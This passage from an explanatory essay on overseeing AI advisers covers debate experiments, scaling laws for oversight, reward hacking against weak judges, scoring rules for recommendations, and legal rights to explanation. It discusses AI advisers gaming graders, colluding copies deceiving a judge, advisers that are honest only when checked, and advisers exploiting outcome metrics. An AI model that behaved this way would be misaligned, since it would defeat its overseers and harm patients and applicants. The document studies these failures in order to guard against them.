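| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

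The changes for people hearing one adviser and for Claude Sonnet 4 hearing a debate could be due to chance. People who heard a debate improved by 16 points, but only from below the 50 percent that guessing would give to not far above it. Across the debate and group discussion experiments, people were right 61 percent of the time after the debate, and 74 percent of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A doctor who heard two systems argue could therefore act on the debate when it left her confident and look for other evidence when it didn't.

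In other studies, accuracy varied with the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), ordinary language models that judged debates about disputed facts were right about 70 percent of the time, a rate similar to that of human judges. Models told to judge as a particular kind of person reached 78.5 percent. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that people judged debates more accurately when they relied on physical evidence, but no way of reasoning protected them from arguments aimed at their biases.

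Most of these experiments with a single adviser made it defend a wrong answer half the time, which makes trusting it look worse than it usually is. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was right most of the time but not always, and gave them difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time. Reading arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong, but did not make them more accurate overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. When an adviser is usually right, then, hearing the other side may help people catch some errors but also lead them to reject some correct advice.

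Oversight gets harder as the gap in ability between judge and adviser widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play against each other in four games that imitate oversight. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which then checked the next, up to a system 400 points above the first overseer on a scale of general ability. At that gap, the stronger side normally wins about ten contests in eleven. The chain would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate but only about 10 percent of the time in spotting malicious code, and both rates would be lower if the final system were stronger. Engels and colleagues assumed that the debaters really oppose each other. Two copies of one adviser with a hidden aim might cooperate to deceive the judge, so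 a hospital should get its critic from a different developer.

### Training against a weak judge

A judge's small mistakes can do more damage in training than in a single consultation. Developers often use one model as a judge to grade another's answers, and train the second model to get high grades. After enough training, the second model learns which wrong answers the judge accepts, a problem called *reward hacking*. Its grades go up while its answers get worse. This is one way training can produce an adviser that aims to satisfy its graders.

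In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a critic prevents reward hacking. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge saw the criticism. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

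Without a critic, the model soon began to exploit the judge, and its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 percent and stayed near that peak through much more training. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain because, in a field without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

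The critic could also exploit the judge. In early experiments, it won almost every time by writing longer and longer criticisms, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also prevents it from explaining a complicated objection. They used mathematics so that they could measure the results, and have not shown that debate would work as well for medical advice.

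### Ruling answers out

People who can't say which answer is right may still know that a particular answer is wrong. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may be sure that the patient's heart is not the problem. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such rejections alone.

Suppose each patient has one of *K* possible diagnoses, and a different specialist is responsible for each. For every patient, the hospital picks one specialist at random and asks whether the diagnosis is hers. If she says no, that rules out one wrong answer, and each wrong answer is equally likely to be the one. A correct adviser never names the diagnosis she has ruled out. A wrong one names it with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If the adviser's accuracy is *A* and it names the ruled-out diagnosis in a share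 *s* of cases, then *s* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), and so

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*s*.

With four possible diagnoses and a clash in 5 percent of cases, the adviser is right about 85 percent of the time.

Rejections carry less information than full answers, so the hospital needs more of them, by a factor of 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*, or about 3.4 in this example. Yin and colleagues tried the method on summaries of medical papers that a model had to sort by disease. Rejections gave an accuracy estimate of 68.8 percent, and full answers gave 70.4 percent. The estimates differed more for a small collection of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, at 10.8 and 19.4 percent, because each rejection ruled out so little. The researchers generated the rejections from known answers instead of asking specialists.

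Choosing the specialist at random also helps against an adviser that is honest only where someone checks. Like Freivalds's coin tosses, it gives every wrong answer the same chance of being caught, as long as the adviser can't predict which specialist the hospital will ask. The protection fails if the specialists all miss the same kinds of error, since an adviser could limit its wrong answers to those. The protection also requires a fixed list of possible answers, exactly one of which is right.

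### Paying an adviser to recommend the best action

A hospital could also try to give the adviser a reason to recommend the better drug, which would be a payment for a human expert and could be the reward in training for an AI system. Rewarding the adviser for accurate predictions is harder than rewarding a weather forecaster, whose forecast doesn't change the weather. The neurologist will prescribe whichever drug the adviser recommends, so nobody will see what the other would have done.

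Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show how this goes wrong with the Brier score, a standard reward for forecasts. It pays twice the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. Suppose drug B controls the seizures of 60 percent of such patients. An adviser that recommends B and honestly predicts this earns on average

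2(0.6² + 0.4²) − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.52.

If the adviser recommends a useless drug and predicts with certainty that the drug will fail, it scores 2 − 1 = 1. The score rewards the adviser for picking the drug whose effect is easiest to predict. It can make the useless drug look best by claiming that the others would do worse, and no one will test that claim.

One remedy is for the decision-maker to choose at random, giving every option some chance, so that any prediction might be tested. Chen, Kash and Ruberry point out that strictly rewarding honest predictions about all the options requires this. A doctor could hardly accept it outside a trial, since she would sometimes have to prescribe a drug she believed was worse. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several other remedies, including payments based on something other than the outcome of the chosen action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024)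 describes a zero-sum competition between several experts, in which one gains only what the others lose. If two advisers know the same things, steering the doctor towards a predictable drug improves both their forecasts equally, so neither gains an advantage.

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose giving the adviser a share in the result. Suppose controlling the seizures is worth 100 and failing to control them is worth 0, and the adviser expects a value of 60 from drug B and 50 from drug A. If it receives a fixed fraction of whatever the patient gains, it does best by recommending B.

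The hospital can also learn how good the adviser expects the result to be by offering the shares at rising prices. Suppose each share pays the full value of the result, and the hospital offers the first at 1, the second at 2 and so on up to 100. An adviser that has recommended B buys shares until the price reaches 60, which reveals its estimate. Its expected profit is 1,770, compared with 1,225 if it had recommended A, so it still prefers to recommend the better drug.

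Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from special cases, every scheme that never rewards bad recommendations amounts to giving or selling such shares. No such scheme can also strictly reward an honest estimate of some other feature of the outcome, such as the chance of a particular side effect, because the adviser would again gain by recommending actions with predictable results. If there are several advisers, the hospital must not let any of them bet against the result, because an adviser that profits from failure has a reason to cause it.

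Giving the adviser a share of the result works only if the share matters more to it than its other aims. With a 1 percent share, it loses only 0.1 on average by recommending A when B is better, so any larger gain from selling A would outweigh the loss. The hospital also has to measure the result correctly. If it counts the seizures patients report, an adviser could do well by recommending a drug that leaves patients too drowsy to report any. The adviser would then have much the same incentive as the system in the vault, which chooses whatever looks best on camera.

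## Carrying out advice one does not understand

A reliable and well-meaning adviser can still give advice that is wrong for the person who has to carry it out. A recommendation is often the first step of a plan, and the later steps may require understanding that the adviser couldn't pass on. A player who copied AlphaZero's bishop detour, for example, would also have to find the queen sacrifice it sets up.

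Suppose the neurologist's second drug works only if the patient raises the dose in five steps, with a blood test before each. This plan is worth 10 if he completes it and 0 if he stops partway. A simpler option, a once-a-day version of his present drug, is worth 6. On average, the plan is worth 10 times his chance of completing it, so it is better only if that chance exceeds 60 percent. If he has a 90 percent chance of managing each step, his chance of completing all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, and he should narrowly prefer the simpler option.

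An AI adviser may recommend the second of two drugs to a patient who skips most of his tablets. If the adviser's record comes from people who took their drugs as prescribed, the second drug may be better when taken that way but still be the wrong choice for him.

### A few strong moves in a weak game

Chess is a good place to study this problem because programs of different strengths can play on from the same position thousands of times. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured what a player gains by cheating only a few times in a game. Two copies of the chess program Stockfish played each other at a rating of 1500, somewhat above beginner level. A third copy, rated 3190 and stronger than the world champion, could replace a few of White's moves with its own. Without help, White averaged about 0.51, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

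| Moves replaced | At random moments | Threshold method | Bellman method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |

Playing one strong move at a random moment made practically no difference. In the threshold method, the helper estimates White's expected score after the move it would play and after the moves the weak player is likely to make. It plays its move as soon as the difference between the two estimates reaches a fixed threshold, which was 0.205 when it could help only once.

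The Bellman method, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, also accounts for the option of saving the help for later. It estimates how much a strong move now would improve the final result if the weak players finished the game by themselves, and compares this with the best improvement expected from waiting. If helping now would add 0.25 but waiting is expected to add 0.30, the Bellman method waits, whereas the threshold method would already have helped.

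A person might gain less than these scores suggest. Stockfish lowers its rating by adding random errors to its choice among good moves, so it may still find the right continuation after receiving a strong move. A human player of the same rating may not understand what the move was for. The helper could also predict its follower unusually well, since both were the same program.

Keren compared the engine games with games between people rated about 1500. When White had an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the engines averaged 0.81 and the people 0.64. The average gap across such comparisons was about 0.08, so Keren estimates that one well-timed move would bring a person about 0.63 instead of 0.71. Even this may be too high, because most of the people in those games had presumably gained their advantages through their own moves, and an advantage that comes from someone else's move may be harder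 to use.

The helper also watched every move and chose when to speak. A person who has to ask for help will ask when she feels puzzled, which may not be when help is most useful.

### Strong engines as poor partners

Keren's helper took the weak player into account when deciding when to step in, but it still played its own best move. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built engines that also choose different moves when they have a weak partner, and tested them in two team versions of chess. In *tag team*, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the two can't consult. In *hand and brain*, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move for a piece of that type.

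The weak partner was Maia, a program that imitates human players, here at a level that about 80 percent of players on a large chess website exceed. The standard strong partner was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. Hamade and colleagues produced alternatives to Leela in three ways:

- *Tree* searches ahead using only Maia's predictions and evaluations, so it expects everyone to play like Maia.
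- *Expector* has models of the other players. In the tag team format, it considers who might make the next two moves and picks the move with the best average result. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves its partner is likely to make with each type of piece.
- *Attuned* is a copy of Leela with further training on games played by mixed teams of Leela and Maia.

Each new engine teamed with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia, so a score above 50 percent means the new engine was a better partner than Leela. The last column gives the engines' scores against Leela in ordinary chess, with Expector and Attuned in their tag team versions. Hamade and colleagues report two slightly different hand-and-brain results for these engines.

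| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55.0–56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0–56.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three new engines were much weaker than Leela at ordinary chess but made better partners. Weakness alone does not explain this, since Maia is also weak and did badly in the strong partner's role. In the tag team games, Expector's moves reduced the team's winning chances by 1.37 percentage points per move, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But Expector's partner reduced them by only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

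Part of this advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. A version of Expector designed only to trick that player scored 62.5 percent, and one designed only to help its own partner scored 57.0 percent. The lower figure is the better guide for a doctor, who has no opponent to trick.

The engines also depended on an accurate model of their partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a version of Stockfish weakened to about the same strength, which made different mistakes, Expector's score fell from 66.5 to 44.0 percent. When its partners were models of 23 individual human players and it had only a generic model to predict them, its median score was 53.3 percent. The study included no human players.

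### Choosing a move for the person who plays on

Later work did test people. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) starts by distinguishing two values of a move. *Q**(*s*, *a*) is the expected result of playing move *a* in position *s* if perfect play follows, and *Q*ₕ(*s*, *a*) is the expected result if the human player continues in her usual way. A chess engine recommends the move with the highest *Q**, but if the player will receive advice only once, the best advice is the move with the highest *Q*ₕ. In the neurologist's case, the plan has a *Q** of 10 and a *Q*ₕ of 10*c*, while the simple option has a value of 6 on both measures.

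To estimate *Q*ₕ, Narayanan and colleagues trained a network on 256 million positions from online games to predict what players of each rating would do and how their games would end. They recruited 20 players for 600 games. Each game began just after either a human-like move, Stockfish's best move or the move fitted to the player's rating, and the participant played on alone. For players rated below 2000, the fitted moves led to significantly better results than Stockfish's. The difference was more than 35 percentage points among the weakest players. The strongest players did equally well with both.

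These differences are large because the researchers chose positions where they expected the fitted move to be at least 20 points better. In simulations from random positions, the fitted move's advantage over Stockfish's was a little over 2 points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for those rated 2400. So the best move is usually good advice for a weak player too, but occasionally very bad advice.

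Long plans that require precision are the likeliest to go wrong. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, models the chance that a player finds the best move as

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)),

where Δ is how much better the best move is than the second best, and Δ₀ measures how large a difference the player can reliably see. Counting a pawn as 100, he sets Δ₀ at 100 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. Suppose a line consists of eight moves, four by each side, and each is half a pawn better than its alternative. The chance of finding all eight is *p*⁸, which is about 95 percent for an expert, 8 percent for an intermediate player and 2 percent for a beginner.

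The model is crude, and missing a move that is only half a pawn better doesn't necessarily ruin the game. But an engine gives the line the same evaluation for all three players, and Barthelemy argues that engines should also show how hard a line is to follow.

### Following some of the advice

People may also abandon a plan because they stop trusting it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) studies decision-makers who sometimes follow an algorithm and sometimes return to their old practice. Such a person can do worse than if she had consistently followed either one.

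In the example with the two drugs, suppose the neurologist has to follow the adviser twice, once to start the plan and once to finish it, and each time she does so with probability 1/2. She chooses the simple option half the time, completes the plan a quarter of the time and abandons it a quarter of the time. On average she gets

0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 5.5,

which is less than the 6 she would get by ignoring the adviser. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss has no upper limit. For anyone who follows advice sometimes but not always, there are problems in which an ideal plan leaves her worse off than her old practice by any amount one cares to name. Their remedy is to include the chance of being followed in the calculation of what to recommend. Here the adviser should recommend the plan only if she follows more than 60 percent of its recommendations. Overriding a verdict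 about a single decision puts only that decision at risk, whereas overriding one step of a plan can waste all the earlier steps.

People who understand a case can also improve on advice by departing from it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 intensive care doctors written cases that were difficult for their AI system. Doctors who saw a single recommended treatment chose one that an expert panel rated optimal 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent if they had always followed the system. Many who received a poor recommendation chose a treatment close to it, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and these choices were optimal far more often than treatments further away. The advice may have made doctors think again, but the 56.3 percent was not significantly better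 than the 47.1 percent that doctors achieved without advice.

Those doctors could adjust a dose because they knew what fluids do. A follower who doesn't know the purpose of a step has to guess. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 people played hand and brain, a form of chess in which one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with it. Their partner was a version of Maia that plays like an average club member, and they could choose their role before each move. One player who had received only a type of piece wondered whether there was "some deeper reasoning I didn't think about", and another said the role led to second-guessing. Moves were worse on turns when players switched roles, though the players may have switched because they were already struggling.

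### What to ask the adviser for

The neurologist can ask which option is best for a patient who will probably miss some of his tablets, instead of which drug is best. She should ask for the value of each option both if he follows it perfectly and if he follows it as well as she expects, because the difference shows how much support could help. If he has a 50 percent chance of completing the plan, the plan is worth 5 and the simple option is better. If weekly calls from a nurse would raise his chance to 80 percent, the plan would be worth 8, which is 2 more than the simple option.

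Fitted advice depends on an accurate model of the follower, and Expector did worse than Leela when its model was wrong. An adviser with other aims, like the hostile advisers in the chess experiments, could also excuse a bad recommendation by saying that the better one was too difficult for the doctor. The hospital can partly guard against this by recording how patients fare when doctors like her act on the advice.

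She should also find out whether the adviser will be available for the later steps, since this can change which first step is best. In simulations by Narayanan and colleagues, moves fitted to the player were better when help was rare, but Stockfish's moves were better when help was frequent. For players rated 800, the fitted moves were better even when the program chose up to half the moves. For players rated 2400, they were better only when it chose up to about one move in 20. So an adviser that will guide her throughout can recommend a more ambitious plan. If its developers may replace it halfway through, she should ask for a plan that she could finish without it.

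An AI system that guides a person at every step can still leave them some choice. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a spreading wildfire. At each step, an AI system marked some of the burning squares as worth treating, and the player had to pick one of them. With the best setting for how many squares to offer, players did about 30 percent better than people playing alone and slightly better than the AI system alone.

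But offering people several options does not always improve their decisions. In the sepsis study, doctors who saw two or three suggested treatments chose an optimal one only 47.9 percent of the time, about as often as doctors without advice. The AI system in the wildfire game was much better than the players, whereas the sepsis system was often wrong about these cases. Its list of options may have drawn doctors towards bad treatments.

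Before the plan starts, the neurologist should ask what to expect at each stage and what result would mean she should stop. Someone who doesn't know the reasons for a plan can't easily tell a temporary setback from a failure. Even move 37 looked like a mistake at first. If the adviser predicts that the man's seizures may increase for three weeks but should be below their old level by the eighth week, she knows not to give up in the second week, and not to continue into the twelfth if they haven't fallen. She should write these predictions down in advance, because it is easy to find an excuse for each disappointing result.

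She can also ask for a reversible first step. Suppose the man could begin with a small dose of the second drug while staying on the first, so that giving up would leave him with a value of 4 instead of 0. The plan is then worth 10*c* + 4(1 − *c*), which exceeds 6 when *c* is above one third. A patient with an even chance of finishing should now try the plan, although he should have refused it when giving up would have left him with 0. Some plans, such as the brain operation, have no reversible first step. Before the operation begins, the man and his doctors need to know that they can manage everything that comes afterwards.

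## Answering for a decision no one can explain

The man with seizures can turn down his neurologist's advice, but many people affected by AI advice have no such choice. Suppose a woman asks her bank to lend her €20,000 to repair her roof. The bank's AI adviser recommends refusing her and gives no reasons. A loan officer spends a few minutes on the file, finds nothing that contradicts the recommendation and signs the refusal. The adviser gave great weight to an unpaid debt owed by another woman with the same name. When the applicant asks why the bank turned her down, the officer can say only that a very reliable system advised it.

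A customer who objects to a bank's decision might want the bank to explain it, compensate her or change it. *Answerability* is the duty to give people reasons for decisions that affect them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes it from blame, which is appropriate only if the person who answers has neither a justification nor an excuse. *Liability* is the duty to pay for harm. The *power to contest* is the power to make someone reconsider a decision and, if it was wrong, change it.

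Of the ways to answer for a decision, liability depends least on being able to explain it. A court can order a bank to pay without knowing how a network weighed a debt, just as it can order a factory owner to pay for an explosion that nobody can explain. But if the applicant has to prove that the bank was careless, the bank will cite the adviser's record in its defense. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, makes proof easier for some people. It treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect if one is likely but too technically complex for the injured person to prove. A patient injured by a faulty adviser could use the directive, but the loan applicant couldn't, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss.

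She keeps only some of her power to contest the decision. She can ask for a second look and correct any mistake she knows about, but she doesn't know the debt is in her file. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, adds that people may accept the facts and still dispute the reasoning. If the debt were really hers, she might reply that she withheld the money because a builder never finished the job. She can't make that argument unless someone tells her the debt counted against her.

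Answerability suffers most. The bank can defend its general policy of following the system's advice by citing test results that show the system is reliable. But if it tells a refused applicant only that "a reliable system advised it", she learns nothing about her own case, because every refused applicant would get the same answer. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University argues in *Rational Opacity* (2026) that even a statistically optimal decision can be unjust if nobody can explain it, contest it or answer for it. This claim needs an argument, since a bank that explained its decisions but made more mistakes would wrongly refuse more people.

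### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

The best-known argument is in the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), which starts with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him. Her modern example is IMPACT, a program that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. The city fired some teachers on the basis of their scores, and their colleague Sarah Bax, who taught maths, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

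Vredenburgh holds that a right must protect an important interest that many people share, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that people could reasonably accept. She calls the interest here *informed self-advocacy*. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives to meet those rules, and get mistakes corrected. This matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them. For example, someone who can't get credit may not be able to repair her house or pay for an education.

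To plan, people need to know what they could do to get a different result. To influence a rule or challenge a decision, they need to know the rule and the reasons for it. The bank might say, for example, that it refuses people with unpaid debts above €1,000 because such people often fail to repay. The applicant would then know at once that something was wrong.

Vredenburgh doesn't ask for an account of every calculation. Her example is an Australian program for detecting welfare overpayments. It spread each person's income evenly over the year, so it flagged many seasonal workers for earning too much in periods when they had earned little or nothing. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong without learning how the program had handled their own files. Vredenburgh also wants institutions to provide free experts, like the caseworkers who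 help people understand welfare rules, because most people have neither the time nor the training to use an explanation on their own.

Vredenburgh suggests that an institution using an opaque system could build a simpler model with similar results and explain that model's rules instead. But if the simple model agrees with the bank's adviser on 95 applicants out of 100, its rules give a false explanation to the other five, who are probably unusual and may have the best grounds for an appeal. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems allow only rough and partly inaccurate explanations. When the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would forbid an opaque procedure that gave people no chance to learn how to meet its rules. She is more lenient about benefits such as jobs, where she thinks it can be enough that all the candidates are equally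 well placed to understand the criteria.

### Whether audits and appeals can do the same work

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) doubts that institutions can provide what a right to explanation demands. An applicant may need to know why a factor counted, not just that it did. A bank might use a long history of loans as a sign of responsibility or merely of wealth, and only the first seems fair. But an automated system may have no reasons of this kind, and its owner may keep their own reasons secret. Taylor therefore suggests judging such systems by their results, so that if a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough reason to object to it.

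Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases a right to an explanation would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that requiring explanations people can check makes decisions less accurate when the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria as it goes along. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanations, though legality, fairness or trust may still require them in particular settings.

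Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the suggestion that evidence of unfairness is enough. Behm applied for several service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the test might be discriminatory and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it.

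In the roof loan example, an explanation would help some wrongly refused applicants see that they have grounds to appeal. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and has enough staff to hear 100 appeals. If no applicant knows whether they have good grounds, 100 appeals will include about five of the wrong refusals. Suppose also that 30 of the 50 wrong refusals resulted from false entries that the applicants would recognise if the bank told them which entries had counted. Those 30 people would appeal, and even if the other 70 appeals came from random applicants, the staff would hear about 31 of the wrong refusals instead of five.

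The bank would also find it hard to publish an accurate error rate because, like a court that detains defendants, it never sees what the people it refused would have done. False entries in credit reports are not especially rare. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that about 5 percent of consumers had errors in a credit report that could lead to worse loan terms.

Taylor is right that audits are better at finding bias, since one refusal can't show that a bank favours the rich. But an audit that found the adviser fair and accurate overall wouldn't help a woman with someone else's debt in her file. She needs to know which facts about her led to the refusal, and that requires much less than explaining how the adviser works.

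### The responsibility gap and the person who signs

If the bank discovers the mistake, it may still be unclear who was responsible. Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People usually hold a manufacturer responsible for a machine's faults and an operator responsible for misusing it, because each knows enough about the machine to control what it does. But a learning machine keeps changing its behaviour in response to experience, so its manufacturer can't predict everything it will do and its operator can't fully control it. Matthias concluded that it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

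The gap seems narrower for an adviser. The bank couldn't have predicted that it would wrongly refuse this applicant, but if 5 percent of its refusals are wrong, it could have predicted about 50 wrong refusals in every 1,000. It can answer for accepting that error rate, and for whether it checked that debts belonged to the right people. Buijsman notes that philosophers dispute whether responsibility is ever absent in such cases, but opacity makes it harder to find out what went wrong and prevent a repeat.

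Another danger is that the wrong person takes the blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain in which a model predicts, a planning program recommends, a person adopts the recommendation and another program carries it out. The law assigns liability at the point of decisive reliance and does not address the stages before and after. In the bank, that point may appear to be the loan officer's signature.

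Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can likewise absorb the blame for an automated system she barely controlled, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

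The loan officer also has a reason to sign even when he has doubts. If he follows the adviser and it is wrong, he can point to its record, but if he overrules it and lends to someone who doesn't repay, the mistake is his alone. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses the term *nominal responsibility* for arrangements in which the person responsible on paper has no real authority to intervene.

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues that someone who authorises a decision needs information about the relevant uncertainty and a real opportunity to change, limit or refuse the decision. A record of who signed may not show that person's grounds for approving it. The paper also allows different people to answer for commissioning a system, maintaining the evidence for it, approving its use and acting on its output. In the bank, the directors should answer for choosing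 the adviser and the testers for its measured reliability. The officer should answer only for what he had the time and information to check, such as whether the debt belonged to the applicant.

### From *Loomis* to the European credit case

American courts faced an early version of this problem in the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison. The judge had seen scores from a program, COMPAS, that put Loomis at high risk of committing another crime. The program's developer treated its method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis could check the facts that went into the scores and the judge had other grounds for it. The court ruled that such a score must not decide a sentence, and that judges must receive a written warning about the program's limits.

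A system that gives only verdicts could therefore contribute to a sentence as long as the judge had independent reasons. It would still be unclear how much the score influenced her. Disclosing the method would have solved only part of the problem. Stanford Rewired's *Here's How to Build Trust in Algorithms* uses the case to illustrate Vredenburgh's view that an explanation should also justify the criteria. Telling Loomis that his criminal record raised his score wouldn't show that it should have. However, Cox (2026) warns in *Hardwiring Hercules?* against expecting too much of judges. She argues that a judge who responds rationally to uncertainty about what she ought to do will often be unable to write an opinion that fully matches how she decided.

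European law now requires more. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a woman known as CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but the credit company, Dun & Bradstreet, said its method was a trade secret. It told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

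An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the company should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which people received the same value. He also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company was telling the truth.

According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automatisierte Bonitätsbeurteilung* (2025), a person subject to an automated credit assessment must get an explanation that enables them to understand the decision and challenge it. A summary on datenrecht.ch says that the company must explain which personal data it used and how, and that neither a bare formula nor a description of every step is enough. The company also can't withhold everything on grounds of secrecy. Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access* explains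 that the company must show the information it wants to protect to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

The judgment doesn't ban opaque advisers, but it rules out "the system said so" as an answer. It suggests that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. As the neurologist could do with the liver value, the bank can remove the debt from the applicant's record and run the adviser again, testing combinations of entries where necessary. If the refusal becomes an approval, the bank can tell her that she was refused because of the debt.

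A person's signature on the refusal may make no legal difference if it merely confirms the adviser's verdict. The bank might argue that the signature exempts it from these rules, since the GDPR's provisions concern decisions based solely on automated processing. But in an earlier case, decided in 2023 and involving the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

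### The EU AI Act and the American test for medical software

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that others make about them with the help of AI. The system must be used for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk, such as judging whether individuals are creditworthy, and the decision must significantly affect the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision". If an AI adviser recommended refusing a loan and a bank officer agreed, the bank could easily describe the system's role. It is less clear what the bank could offer as the main elements if the officer had no other grounds.

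Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or stop it. An adviser that gives only verdicts might satisfy this if it came with good information about where it fails. But an officer who can't tell a good verdict from a bad one won't know when to use the power to disregard the adviser.

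Under the Act's original timetable, both articles would have applied to credit decisions from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't name Article 86, but that article depends on the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, which are also postponed. For now, the applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

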